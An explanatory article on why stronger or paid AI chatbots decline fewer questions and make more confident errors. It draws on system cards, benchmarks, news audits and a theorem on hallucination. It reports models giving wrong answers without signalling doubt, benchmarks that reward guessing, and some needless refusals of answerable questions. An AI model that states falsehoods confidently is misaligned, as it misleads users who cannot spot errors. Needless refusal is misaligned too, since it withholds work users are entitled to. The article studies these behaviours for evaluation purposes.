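# Why more capable or paid AI models sometimes hedge less and make more confident errors

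## What it means for a model to answer, hedge or decline

Large language models are the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. When asked a factual question, a model may answer correctly, answer incorrectly, or say that it doesn't know. Developers have made each generation of models better at answering correctly. On several tests, though, the better models also say "I don't know" less often, and they give confident wrong answers to many of the questions that earlier models left unanswered. Such an error is usually called a hallucination, which OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) describes as a model confidently generating an answer that isn't true.

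In April 2025, for example, OpenAI released a model called o3 and compared it with an older one, o1, on PersonQA, a set of questions about publicly available facts about people. The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) reports that o3 got 59% of the questions right, up from 47% for o1, but also got 33% wrong, up from 16%, so wrong answers rose more than right ones. OpenAI said that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", both true and false, and that the cause needed more research.

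OpenAI labels the second pair of figures "hallucination rate" and gives no formula, but they appear to be shares of all questions. On SimpleQA, another set of short factual questions in the same card, right and wrong answers add up to 100% for o3 and 99% for o4-mini, a smaller model. If PersonQA is scored the same way, o1 left about 37% of its questions unanswered and o3 about 8%.

The pattern persists in newer models. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reported that the model was more accurate overall than Opus 4.8 but hallucinated factual claims slightly more. Testers also found a "surprising number" of cases in which it stated an answer confidently while unsure of it.

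### Declining, hedging and refusing

For a question with a single right answer, OpenAI sorts responses into accurate ones, errors and abstentions. A model abstains, or declines, when it gives no answer because it lacks the knowledge to. It hedges when it gives an answer but expresses doubt about it, as in "it may be 1912", and that answer is still either right or wrong.

Graders differ on whether a heavily hedged answer counts as an answer or an abstention. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 6,000 hard factual questions from the testing company Artificial Analysis, counts a question as "not attempted" only when the response contains no answer. The grading prompt in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) also accepts expressions of high uncertainty as abstention. If a model gave the wrong answer "possibly 28.0, but I am really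 not sure", the first grader would mark it as an error, and the second could well mark it as an abstention. This difference affects any claim about a trend. If a model stopped hedging but otherwise kept giving the same answers, abstention would fall under the second method and stay the same under the first.

Models also turn down requests on safety grounds, for instance when someone asks for help with a weapon. *Know Your Limits*, a research survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), uses "abstention" for the whole spectrum, including refusals to avoid harm and expressions of uncertainty. That definition is too broad here, because safety refusals and admissions of ignorance can change independently. On OpenAI's test of whether models comply with harmless requests that sound dangerous, o1 and o3 scored almost the same, 0.86 and 0.84. Yet the share of PersonQA questions left unanswered seems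 to have dropped from 37% with o1 to 8% with o3. Some of o1's unanswered questions may not have been admissions of ignorance, because questions about people can also prompt refusals on privacy grounds, and OpenAI did not break down the unanswered questions by reason.

A model may say "I don't know" even when it has the answer. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) added "Unknown" as an option to true-or-false questions and found that accuracy dropped sharply. Models declined questions they could answer, even though the correct answers appeared in their written reasoning and in the middle layers of the network. A model that declines less may therefore be losing some needless caution as well as some useful caution.

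### The measures, on an invented example

Suppose two models take the same 100 questions. Model A gets 40 right and 15 wrong, and declines 45. Model B gets 55 right and 40 wrong, and declines 5. In the formulas below, C is the number of correct answers, W the number of wrong answers, D the number of questions declined, and N the total number of questions.

| Measure | Formula | Model A | Model B | Looks better |
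|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer rate | (C + W) / N | 55% | 95% | depends on the use |
| Accuracy | C / N | 40% | 55% | B |
| Error rate | W / N | 15% | 40% | A |
| Accuracy when answering | C / (C + W) | 73% | 58% | A |
| Hallucination rate | W / (W + D) | 25% | 89% | A |
| Net score | 100 × (C − W) / N | 25 | 15 | A |

On the same 100 responses, B's accuracy, the figure that most benchmarks report, is 15 points higher than A's, but its error rate is also 25 points higher.

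B's higher accuracy could come entirely from guessing more often, or B might also know more. Suppose A had guessed at 40 of the 45 questions it declined and got 15 of them right. It would then have 55 right, 40 wrong and 5 declined, which is exactly B's record, without knowing anything new. The totals alone can't show which explanation is correct, and much of the dispute over why stronger models decline less is about this question.

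The pairing of answer rate with accuracy when answering comes from selective prediction, an older field that studies systems that may pass on hard cases. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the field to Chow (1970), who worked out when a classifier should reject a case, given the penalties for a mistake and for a rejection. In this field, answer rate is called coverage, and the share of wrong answers among those given is called risk. A system that answers only when it is very sure has low coverage and low risk. As it answers more doubtful cases, its coverage rises and its risk usually does too. A's risk is 27% at 55% coverage, and B's is 42% at 95%.

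The term "hallucination rate" has at least two meanings. OpenAI uses it for wrong answers as a share of all questions, which is the error rate in the table. Jackson and colleagues use it for wrong answers as a share of all responses that were not fully correct, including partly correct answers (the invented example has none). If the unanswered shares worked out above are right, the second definition would raise o3's rate on PersonQA from 33% to about 80%, and o1's from 16% to about 30%. From here on, "hallucination rate" has the second meaning.

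In that second sense, the rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of holding back when it fails to get something right. It is a poor guide to how many errors a user will meet. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current edition of the benchmark, one of the three lowest hallucination rates, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, which by its name has only 1.7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting has an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67, so it must be wrong on about 12% of the questions, which is more than half of the 21% it does not get right. Because the rate is a share of only the questions a model fails to get right, a very knowledgeable model can have a high rate with a modest number of errors.

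The choice of measure also affects how real models rank. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the model ranked first on AA-Omniscience for accuracy and net score but 15th for hallucination rate, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI.

Net score combines gains and losses in one number. A correct answer earns a point, a wrong answer loses a point, and declining scores zero. Jackson and colleagues chose that penalty, and another choice could reverse the result. If each wrong answer instead deducts k points, A scores 40 − 15k and B scores 55 − 40k, so they tie at k = 0.6. B is the better model if a wrong answer does less than 0.6 times as much harm as a correct answer does good, and A is better if it does more. Because k may be close to zero for pub-quiz practice but is presumably far above one for drug doses, no single benchmark can determine which model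 is better for every user.

A model that declined every question would get a net score of zero, which would have placed it fourth of the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues first tested. They consider this a rare problem in practice, since even the most reticent of those models attempted 42% of the questions. A more common weakness of net score is that opposite changes can cancel out. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.1 has a net score of 0.57 on the public AA-Omniscience questions (the scale seems to run from −1 to 1), slightly below its predecessor Mythos 5 and within the error bars. Yet Mythos 5.1 declined fewer questions than Mythos 5 and gave both more right and more wrong answers.

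Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often the model is right. Of all the answers that a well-calibrated model gives with 80% confidence, about 80% are correct. Calibration does not appear in the table because counts of right and wrong answers are not enough to calculate it. The model may state its confidence in its reply, or researchers may estimate it from the probabilities that the model assigns to possible answers. A well-calibrated model can still answer without expressing its doubt. To borrow OpenAI's example, a model that does not know someone's birthday might put a probability of 1 in 365 on September 10, which is perfectly calibrated, and then simply reply "September 10". Jackson and colleagues use the word more loosely. They say that models with low hallucination rates have strong calibration, although calculating that rate involves no measure of confidence.

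### How models acquire these habits

Models are trained in stages, and the rival explanations for confident errors differ on which stage is responsible. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word across huge amounts of text. OpenAI points out that this text does not label statements as true or false, so the model learns what fluent statements look like, and rare facts that follow no pattern are hard to get right.

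Developers later train the model on human preferences. People compare alternative responses, and developers adjust the model towards the kind that people prefer. Anthropic, for example, uses crowd workers to make these comparisons.

Reasoning training is a form of reinforcement learning in which a model works through a problem at length and earns a reward for a correct final answer. OpenAI used large-scale reinforcement learning to train its whole "o" series, including o1 and o3, to reason. The presence of reasoning training therefore can't explain why o1 and o3 differ on PersonQA, though the amount or kind of training might.

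### Larger, newer or dearer

"More capable or paid" runs together three comparisons that can come apart.

People usually expect a larger model, meaning one with more parameters, to make fewer errors. OpenAI's o4-mini got 36% of PersonQA right and 48% wrong, worse than o3 on both counts. OpenAI said it expected this because smaller models have less world knowledge and tend to hallucinate more. But it has also argued that a small model can more easily recognize its limits. A model that has no Māori can respond that it doesn't know, while one that has a little must estimate how reliable its answer is. Both points seem right, but they imply opposite effects of size, so the overall effect has to be measured. Good data are scarce for the leading commercial models, whose developers rarely publish parameter counts.

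A newer model differs from its predecessor in many ways, including its training text, its later training and often its size. Declining fell from o1 to o3, but comparing the two doesn't show which change was responsible. Newer models do not always decline less. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini declined 1% of questions and got 24% right and 75% wrong. The later gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% and got 22% right and 26% wrong, so errors fell by about two-thirds while accuracy barely changed.

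Price is a separate distinction, because a newer model can cost less than the one it replaces. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 at a lower price than Fable 5.1, charging $8 per million tokens (short pieces of text) read and $40 per million written, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Users can also pay more for the same model by choosing a higher effort setting, which lets it reason for longer before answering. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports that the top setting costs $26.54 per task on the company's general test of ability, the highest of the 73 models in its cost ranking.

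Effort settings allow an unusually clean comparison because the model stays the same. On AA-Omniscience v1.1, Fable 5.2 had an accuracy of 77%, 78% and 79% at its three highest settings, with net scores of 64, 65 and 67. Subtracting the net score from the accuracy gives error rates of about 13%, 13% and 12%. For this model on this test, more effort produced a few more right answers without increasing the number of wrong ones.

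The effect of a subscription is harder to isolate. The paid tier of a chatbot may run a larger or newer model, search the web more, or be given different instructions by its maker. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism compared free and paid AI search tools as whole products in 2025, so any difference between the tiers could have affected its results.

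## The studies that found stronger and paid models declining less

### GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM models up to 2023

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tracked how often 32 models answered correctly, answered wrongly or gave no answer. The models date from 2020 to 2023, the years in which language models turned from text generators into chatbots, and better ones have since replaced them. Ten are from OpenAI's GPT family, ranging from the smallest GPT-3, with 350 million parameters, to GPT-4. Ten are LLaMA models from Meta, and twelve are BLOOM models from BigScience, an open research project.

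The researchers distinguish two ways of improving a model. Scaling up means using more parameters, training text and computing power. Shaping up covers what developers do after pretraining, such as teaching the model to follow instructions, training it on human feedback or filtering its output. Three LLaMA and six BLOOM models come in both a raw and a shaped-up version with the same pretraining, which helps separate the effect of shaping from the effect of size.

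The models worked on five sets of tasks: adding numbers of up to 100 digits, unscrambling anagrams, naming the largest city within a given distance of another, answering multiple-choice science questions, and transforming information (for instance, moving the times on a conference agenda). The researchers worded every question in 15 ways, drawing on textbooks, exams and the internet, so that the results would not depend on one phrasing. They collected about 4.2 million responses, too many to grade by hand, and used simple automatic rules to sort them into correct, incorrect and avoidant.

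The "avoidant" category is broader than declining. It includes admissions of ignorance, refusals on ethical grounds, and output that doesn't answer the question, such as when a raw model, which only continues text, follows one sum with another.

Both accuracy and the number of wrong answers rose as models became larger and received more fine-tuning and human feedback. In the GPT family, avoidance fell drastically between the smallest GPT-3 and text-davinci-003, a 2022 model that OpenAI trained on human feedback, and wrong answers replaced much of it. Avoidance rose slightly with GPT-3.5-turbo, then almost disappeared with GPT-4. The LLaMA models changed in the same direction, but less.

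Zhou and colleagues summarize the change by calculating wrong / (wrong + avoidant), the share of a model's failures that are wrong answers. They call it ultracrepidarianism, an old word for giving opinions on things one knows nothing about. It is the same as the hallucination rate, except that it uses a broader definition of avoidance.

The ratio rose steeply with the computing power used in training. Wrong answers did not become rarer as models grew, and among the raw models they became considerably more common. This matters because a very accurate model can have a high ratio and still make few errors. Shaped-up models avoided far fewer questions than raw ones and gave far more wrong answers, so both size and later training seem to have contributed in these model families.

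It is harder to say how much of the drop in avoidance was a loss of useful caution. When raw models didn't answer, they mostly produced text that nobody could interpret as an answer, and losing that doesn't make a model less honest. When shaped-up models avoided a question, they were more likely to say that they didn't know. The researchers consider this a positive trend, but it was inconsistent and too small to make up for the overall drop. OpenAI had already trained both GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 to reply to people, so the change between them is better evidence of lost caution than the change from raw models to chatbots.

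### Difficulty, and what people notice

If a model avoided questions it was likely to get wrong, it would avoid hard questions more often than easy ones. To test for this, Zhou and colleagues measured difficulty by asking people recruited online how likely a person was to fail each kind of task. The resulting scores run from 0 to 100 and give the expected percentage of failures. For example, unscrambling "efe" scores 18, and unscrambling a 16-letter word scores 97.

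The models got more questions wrong as difficulty rose, so human expectations are a fair guide to where they will fail. But avoidance hardly rose. There were only a few weak correlations between avoidance and difficulty, including those for the last three GPT models on anagrams, cities and science. In some other cases, avoidance rose at first and then levelled off while the questions kept getting harder.

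The models also made errors on easy questions. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5-turbo mainly at medium and high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy tasks, except that it was almost perfect on the easier science questions. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy on even the easiest questions. Users therefore had no range of difficulty in which they could rely on these models to either answer correctly or decline to answer. Rewording the question didn't reliably prevent errors either. Shaped-up models gave more consistent results across the 15 phrasings, but some variation remained at every level of difficulty.

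These errors matter more because people often miss them. In a second survey, participants marked each model output as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or said they were unsure. They often accepted wrong answers as correct, even on questions they could recognize as hard. This mistake was rare enough to be considered safe only on easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, presumably because people can easily redo a short sum or check whether the letters match.

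A newer experiment suggests that how often a chatbot declines to answer has little effect on how accurate people think its answers are. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), about 600 participants saw a system that never refused, refused occasionally or refused often, with or without an explanation. They rated its definite answers as equally accurate in every condition. The gap between their ratings of genuine answers and of hallucinations also stayed about the same. If that holds for real products, users will not trust a chatbot less when it stops declining, or trust its answers more when it declines often.

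Zhou and colleagues list several limits. Their participants were mostly not experts, so difficulty scores run high on some tasks, and they had no data on how often people use each of the 15 phrasings. The most important limit today is that they left out models that hand work to outside tools or reason at length, which they say "may show different dynamics". Chatbots now commonly search the web and reason at length, so the study can't show how current models behave.

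### Free and paid search tools

The best-known evidence about price comes from products that search the web. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in March 2025 by Columbia University's Tow Center, tested eight search tools: ChatGPT Search, Perplexity, Perplexity Pro, DeepSeek Search, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini, and xAI's Grok 2 and Grok 3 (beta).

The researchers picked ten articles at random from each of 20 news publishers, took an excerpt from each article, and asked every tool to name the headline, publisher, date and web address. That made 200 queries per tool and 1,600 in all. To keep the task easy, they used excerpts that brought up the original article among the first three results when pasted into Google.

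The researchers checked by hand whether each response gave the right article, publisher and web address. They labelled a response "correct" if it got all three right, "correct but incomplete" if it got some right but left information out, "partially incorrect" if it mixed right and wrong details, and "completely incorrect" if it got nothing right. Two other labels covered cases where the tool provided no information and where the publisher blocked the tool's crawler, the program that collects web pages for it.

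Together, the tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. Perplexity's free version got 37% wrong and Grok 3 got 94%. The tools rarely used phrases such as "it's possible" or admitted that they could not find the article. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles and never declined to answer. It signalled a lack of confidence in only 15 of its 200 responses, so at least 119 of its wrong answers carried no warning.

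The Tow Center compared Perplexity Pro ($20 a month) and Grok 3 ($40 a month) with their free counterparts, Perplexity and Grok 2. Both paid versions answered more queries correctly but also had higher error rates, which the Tow Center attributes mainly to their tendency to give a definite wrong answer where the free version declined. The same pattern appeared with o1 and o3 on PersonQA, where a higher answer rate came with more right answers and more wrong ones.

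TechSpot, a technology news site, describes the gain in right answers as slight. If Grok 3, the paid version, was wrong on 94% of 200 queries, it got at most 12 fully right. Grok 2 must have got fewer, so Grok 3's advantage was at most 12 articles.

Grok 3 also gave 154 links that led to error pages, and the Tow Center notes that it often made up an address even when it had identified the article correctly. The scoring counts such a response as partially incorrect at best. A made-up link fails someone who wants to find the article, but this is a different error from confidently naming the wrong article, and the 94% includes both.

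Copilot was the only one of the eight tools that declined more queries than it answered. TechSpot gives a breakdown for a tool that answered only 96 of its 200 queries, which can only be Copilot: 16 answers were completely correct, 14 partially correct and 66 completely incorrect. About 70% of its answers were therefore wrong, which shows that a tool can decline often and still answer many queries it should have declined. Copilot was also the only tool with a publicly known crawler that none of the 20 publishers blocked, so a lack of access does not explain why it declined so often.

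Some of the other non-answers had little to do with knowledge. Gemini declined excerpts that seemed to concern politics, with the message that it could not help with elections and political figures at the moment, even when the publisher allowed its crawler. Under the distinction drawn earlier, these are refusals based on company policy rather than abstentions.

The Tow Center acknowledges limits to its test. The queries may not resemble what people usually ask, the researchers could see only part of how each tool gets access to articles, and they did not intend the results to represent all models or news organizations. They ran each query once and expected a second run to produce different outputs.

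That last limit affects single answers more than totals. With 200 queries, an error rate of 37% has a margin of roughly plus or minus seven percentage points from chance alone, so the gap between Perplexity and Grok 3 is certainly real. A slight difference in correct answers between a free and a paid version could easily be noise. Later tests confirm that chatbots vary from one run to the next. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same 22 questions to leading models every day for ten weeks for its report *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, and found clear failures of consistency in a handful of cases.

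The comparison also covers only two pairs of free and paid products. In one pair, the paid product ran a newer model than the free one, so the difference may not be due to price.

### Chatbots asked about the news

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, regularly asks the leading chatbots about false claims in circulation and records whether they debunk each claim, repeat it or give no response. According to its report *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), the non-response rate across ten chatbots fell from 31% in August 2024 to zero in August 2025, while the share of responses repeating the false claim rose from 18% to 35%.

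NewsGuard's headline is about the rise in false claims. But if debunks, false claims and non-responses add up to 100%, as they do in its July figures, debunks must have risen too, from about 51% to 65%. Non-responses fell by 31 points, of which about 14 went to debunks and 17 to false claims. A rough net score, debunks minus false claims, barely changed over the year.

| Month | Debunked | Repeated the claim | No response | Debunked minus repeated |
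|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 51% | 18% | 31% | 33 |
| July 2025 | 75% | 20% | 5% | 55 |
| August 2025 | 65% | 35% | 0% | 30 |

The middle row comes from NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), which covered 11 chatbots. The rate of false claims rose from 20% in July 2025 to 35% in August, nearly as large a change as the one over the whole year. False claims and non-responses together fell from 40% in June to 25% in July. Because the rates vary this much from month to month, comparing two single months is weak evidence that errors nearly doubled over the year. The fall in non-responses is better supported, since the rate was already down to 5% in July.

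NewsGuard attributes both changes to web search. A chatbot without search could say that its training data ended before the event. With search, it finds something to say about almost any story, but what it finds may be propaganda planted for chatbots to find. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) adds that the makers had updated their chatbots to respond to more prompts, and that this and web access also made them more useful and accurate for some questions.

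A chatbot can make more errors without declining less often. The Decoder, a news site about AI, reports from the same audit that Perplexity debunked every false claim in August 2024 but repeated almost half of them a year later. It had already been answering every question in 2024, so its new errors replaced correct answers. A drop in the quality of its sources would explain that better than a loss of caution.

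The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC also found very few refusals. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries questioned ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025, and journalists graded the responses. The assistants refused 17 of 3,113 questions (0.5%), compared with 3% in a round the BBC ran alone in December 2024. Among responses to the 30 questions that all the broadcasters shared, 45% had at least one significant problem and 20% had a significant problem with accuracy.

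The report includes several wrong answers that showed no sign of doubt. When asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini replied in Finnish that they hadn't been, and suggested that the user might be thinking of a science fiction film. Two astronauts had spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days. Copilot named Francis as the current pope in a response that also gave the date of his death.

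The fall in refusals from 3% to 0.5% compares one broadcaster in the first round with 22 in the second. For the BBC alone, refusals fell from 13 to 1. Gemini accounted for 12 of the 13 and had stopped refusing altogether by the second round, so the decline came from a change in one company's product. Gemini also made fewer errors. The share of its BBC responses with significant accuracy problems fell from 46% to 25%, while the share for all the assistants fell from 31% to 25%. The second round may have been somewhat easier, because the broadcasters had to choose questions further ahead and so included fewer fast-moving stories.

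The BBC also switched from paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the first round to free versions in the second, with no visible effect on refusals. In each round, the three assistants together refused just one of the BBC's questions. At least some refusals in the wider study were not due to a lack of knowledge. When Norway's public broadcaster asked about a doctor accused of abusing patients, Copilot replied that the topic was off-limits, and the EBU suspects a safety filter.

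Chatbots did rather well on similar questions in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). The American broadcaster worked with NewsGuard to ask six chatbots 30 questions based on false stories from Russia, China and Iran, and the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. NPR graded differently from NewsGuard's monthly audits and did not report non-responses separately, so its result cannot be added to the table above.

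NPR looked at where hedges appear. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally, Meta AI presented the false story as reporting by a French magazine, which had never published it. It didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. Meta AI would get credit for that sentence in a count of hedges, though many readers would have stopped before reaching it.

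Questions that contain a mistake are still a weak point. In February 2026, researchers at Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI) asked six commercial chatbots 2,100 questions about same-day news. Many of the chatbots scored above 90% on multiple-choice questions, but they did much worse when a question's premise was slightly wrong. A good response has to challenge the premise, which takes some of the same restraint as declining to answer.

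### Free and paid tiers in 2026

No comparison from 2026 appears to have repeated the Tow Center's test or counted how often free and paid tiers decline, though some tests compare tiers on other measures. *AI conversation audit* (Scherr, 2026) simulated 1,320 health conversations with three tiers of model to study qualities of the responses other than accuracy. The Washington Times (2026) reported on research into how ChatGPT responds to mentally unstable users, which found that the free version did worse than GPT-5 by a statistically meaningful margin. The research found no such difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5, successive default models for paying users.

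The News International's *Can you trust AI chatbots with your holiday shopping?* (2026) describes the study that comes closest to testing factual errors. Product.ai, a start-up that checks claims about products and so has a commercial interest in the subject, put 220 shopping questions to the free and paid versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity. It asked each question five times, which avoids the Tow Center's problem of relying on single runs.

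Claude made what Product.ai calls costly errors 44% of the time on its free tier and 21% on its paid tier. Gemini's rates were 56% and 54%. The paid tiers of ChatGPT and Perplexity had lower rates, 17% and 14%. Where the article gives figures for both tiers, the paid tier made fewer errors or almost as many, the reverse of what the Tow Center found in 2025. The article does not report how many questions each tier declined, so Claude's paid version may have halved its errors by knowing more, searching better or declining more often.

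## The view that scoring rewards guessing

In a September 2025 post, OpenAI attributes confident errors partly to the way people grade models. It compares a model to a student taking a multiple-choice test, who might get lucky by guessing but will certainly get nothing for a blank answer. Most benchmarks rank models by accuracy, so a model that guesses will usually place above an equally knowledgeable model that admits it doesn't know. This gives developers who want a good ranking a reason to build models that guess.

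Rewarding guesses leads to errors only when a model has gaps in its knowledge, which OpenAI traces to pretraining. OpenAI doesn't think these gaps make hallucinations inevitable, since a model can decline to answer when it is unsure. On this view, hallucinations persist partly because scoring doesn't reward declining.

### What a guess is worth

Suppose a benchmark gives 1 point for a right answer, takes away L points for a wrong one and gives 0 for declining. (L is the penalty that appeared as k in the invented example of models A and B.) If a model has probability p of being right, its average score from answering is

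p × 1 − (1 − p) × L = p(1 + L) − L

Declining earns 0, so answering pays when p(1 + L) is greater than L, which is the same as

p > L / (1 + L)

The fraction on the right is the confidence threshold.

| Penalty for an error (L) | Confidence threshold | Average score from answering when 20% sure | Average score from answering when 80% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.2 | +0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.6 | +0.6 |
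| 3 | 75% | −2.2 | +0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −7.0 | −1.0 |

Ranking models by accuracy sets L, the penalty for a wrong answer, at 0, so any chance of being right makes a guess worthwhile. The 1-in-365 birthday guess from OpenAI's post earns about 0.003 points on average when L is 0 and loses about 0.99 when L is 1.

Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, credits this rule to Chow's 1970 work and gives a more general version. If a right answer earns R points, a wrong one W and declining A, the threshold is (A − W) / (R − W). A benchmark can therefore discourage guessing by giving some credit for declining, without penalizing wrong answers. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one zero, a quarter of a point for "I don't know" puts the threshold at 25%. Two scoring systems with the same threshold also rank models in the same order, even if their point values differ.

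The right threshold depends on what the model is for. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a test of systems that answer questions from a collection of documents, uses a penalty of 4. That gives a threshold of 80%, the confidence its researchers want from such an assistant.

The derivation assumes that the model has a good estimate of p. A model that is 90% confident in answers that are right half the time will keep answering under a 75% threshold and lose points. A penalty can make declining worthwhile, but a model that can't distinguish its guesses from its knowledge can't reliably decline when it should.

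### Two small models on SimpleQA

OpenAI illustrates the problem with the SimpleQA results of o4-mini and the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini. The older model answered slightly more questions correctly (24% against 22%) but far more incorrectly (75% against 26%). A leaderboard that showed only accuracy would put o4-mini two points ahead.

With a penalty of L per error, o4-mini scores 24 − 75L and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores 22 − 26L. They tie when L is 2/49, or about 0.04. If a wrong answer does even a twentieth as much harm as a right answer does good, gpt-5-thinking-mini is the better model.

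| Penalty (L) | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 22 |
| 0.04 | 21 | 21 |
| 1 | −51 | −4 |
| 3 | −201 | −56 |

The tipping point is so low because o4-mini answered about 51 more questions per hundred but got only 2 more right. If the two models have roughly the same knowledge, those extra answers were right about 4% of the time, which is close to blind guessing. OpenAI rounded its percentages, so the true tipping point could be anywhere from about 0.02 to 0.06, which is still very low.

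The results in the table look worse for gpt-5-thinking-mini than OpenAI's presentation suggests. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer gains, both models score below zero, and a program that always replied "I don't know" would beat them. The newer model was right on only 46% of the questions it answered, so by that standard it was still answering too often.

Ravikumar finds the same reversals among eight models from 2024. GPT-4o came second on accuracy, with 38% right. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, it drops to sixth, just below Claude 3 Haiku, which answered a quarter of the questions and got only 5% of the total right. With a penalty of 2, Claude 3 Sonnet comes first and o1-preview, the most accurate of the eight, falls to fifth. Claude 3 Sonnet declined 75% of the questions and got under 6% right, so it's hard to call it the most useful model in the group.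 Ranking by accuracy can reward guessing, but a stiff penalty can put a model first even if it answers very few questions correctly.

### Why there is so much to guess at

A model could rank well without guessing if it knew nearly everything. OpenAI explains why pretraining doesn't teach a model that much by comparing two ways of labelling photos of pets. A program can learn to label them as cats or dogs because each kind has a recognizable look. But no program, however advanced, could learn to predict the pets' birthdays from the photos. Spelling has patterns a model can learn, as the cat and dog photos do, and large models rarely misspell words. Facts that follow no pattern and rarely appear in the training text can't be predicted, just as the birthdays can't.

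Kalai and Vempala, who both also contributed to OpenAI's post, turned this idea into a theorem in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). They distinguish arbitrary facts from systematic ones. Their example of an arbitrary fact is that a certain Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at a particular place last Tuesday, which nobody could work out from other facts. A systematic fact, such as 572 being less than 120,523, follows from a rule that a model can learn.

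The theorem concerns an idealized model that is trained on n true statements of arbitrary fact and then produces statements without a prompt. The key quantity is the number of facts that appeared exactly once in training, divided by n. Statisticians have used this ratio since the 1950s to estimate how much of a population a sample has missed. If half of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species seen only once, the chance that the next bird will be a new species is about one half.

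The same goes for facts. If half of the training statements appeared once, about half of all future true statements of that kind will be ones the model hasn't seen. A model that is calibrated, in the sense that its output matches the frequencies of real text, has to devote about half of its output to statements it hasn't seen. But it can't tell which of those are true, and the false possibilities vastly outnumber the true ones. Alexa Wilkins could have eaten thousands of other lunches. So nearly all of that half will be false. In its simplest form, the theorem is

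share of false statements ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − two small terms

One of the small terms shrinks the more the possible falsehoods outnumber the facts. The other is 7 divided by the square root of the number of statements, or 0.007 for a million statements. Kalai and Vempala also construct a calibrated model that makes up little more than the minimum, so no general proof could raise that minimum by much.

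The result gives different predictions for different kinds of fact. What someone ate for lunch is usually mentioned at most once, so a pretrained model should invent lunches freely. Titles of books and articles appear repeatedly in catalogues, CVs and reference lists, so there is no statistical reason for a model to invent them. Models became notorious for inventing them anyway, and Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited capacity may be the cause. More training text wouldn't necessarily make models invent fewer lunches, because in many large collections the share of items that appear only once stays about constant as the collection grows.

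They also explain why a pretrained model would fabricate instead of giving up halfway. Its training text contains few sentences that break off with the writer admitting ignorance, so the model rarely produces one. It mostly has to learn to decline in later training. Kalai and Vempala expect that training to reduce hallucination but make calibration somewhat worse, so they don't consider hallucination inevitable either.

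The theorem rests on strong assumptions. *Innovation* (2026), which derives further lower limits, points out that one version of the result no longer guarantees anything once the training text is too large compared with the number of unseen statements. Another version avoids this by assuming that the probabilities of the unseen statements are regular.

Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the prediction in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They began with bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it, and trained each on 10,000 facts about films, listing actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. They varied the share of facts that appeared once by changing how often facts were repeated. As that share rose from 0% to 100%, false statements rose from about 0% to about 50% of the output. The gap between 100% and 50% is consistent with the theorem because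 miscalibration also rose.

They then fine-tuned four small language models, versions of T5 and GPT-2, on invented biographies. Again, the models made fewer false statements when fewer facts appeared only once in the training data. They also made the models overconfident on purpose by repeating 5% of the biographies ten times. Doing this late in training cut false statements by roughly 40% in the smallest T5 model, without making it worse at recalling facts when prompted. In the GPT-2 models, late repetition increased false statements, but repetition at the start reduced them by 8–10%.

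These results support the direction of the theorem, but Miao and Kearns don't draw conclusions about exact sizes because the numbers varied a lot between kinds of model. The models are also tiny by current standards. The journal's two reviewers were Kalai and Vempala themselves, so the paper has had less independent scrutiny than usual.

The theorem is also about what a model writes unprompted, while benchmarks test its answers to questions. Miao and Kearns measured both and warn that a model can do well on one and badly on the other. Rare facts are a good explanation for why there are questions a model can only guess at, but the theorem doesn't predict how many questions a chatbot will get wrong or decline to answer.

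### How benchmarks treat a declined answer

OpenAI says that accuracy-only scoreboards dominate. Ravikumar examined four tests: MMLU (general knowledge), HellaSwag (completing sentences), HumanEval (programming) and GSM8K (school mathematics). All four award no points for declining to answer. MMLU and HellaSwag are multiple-choice tests with four options, so picking at random earns an average of 0.25 points per question. On the other two, a guess earns points only if the model has some idea of the answer.

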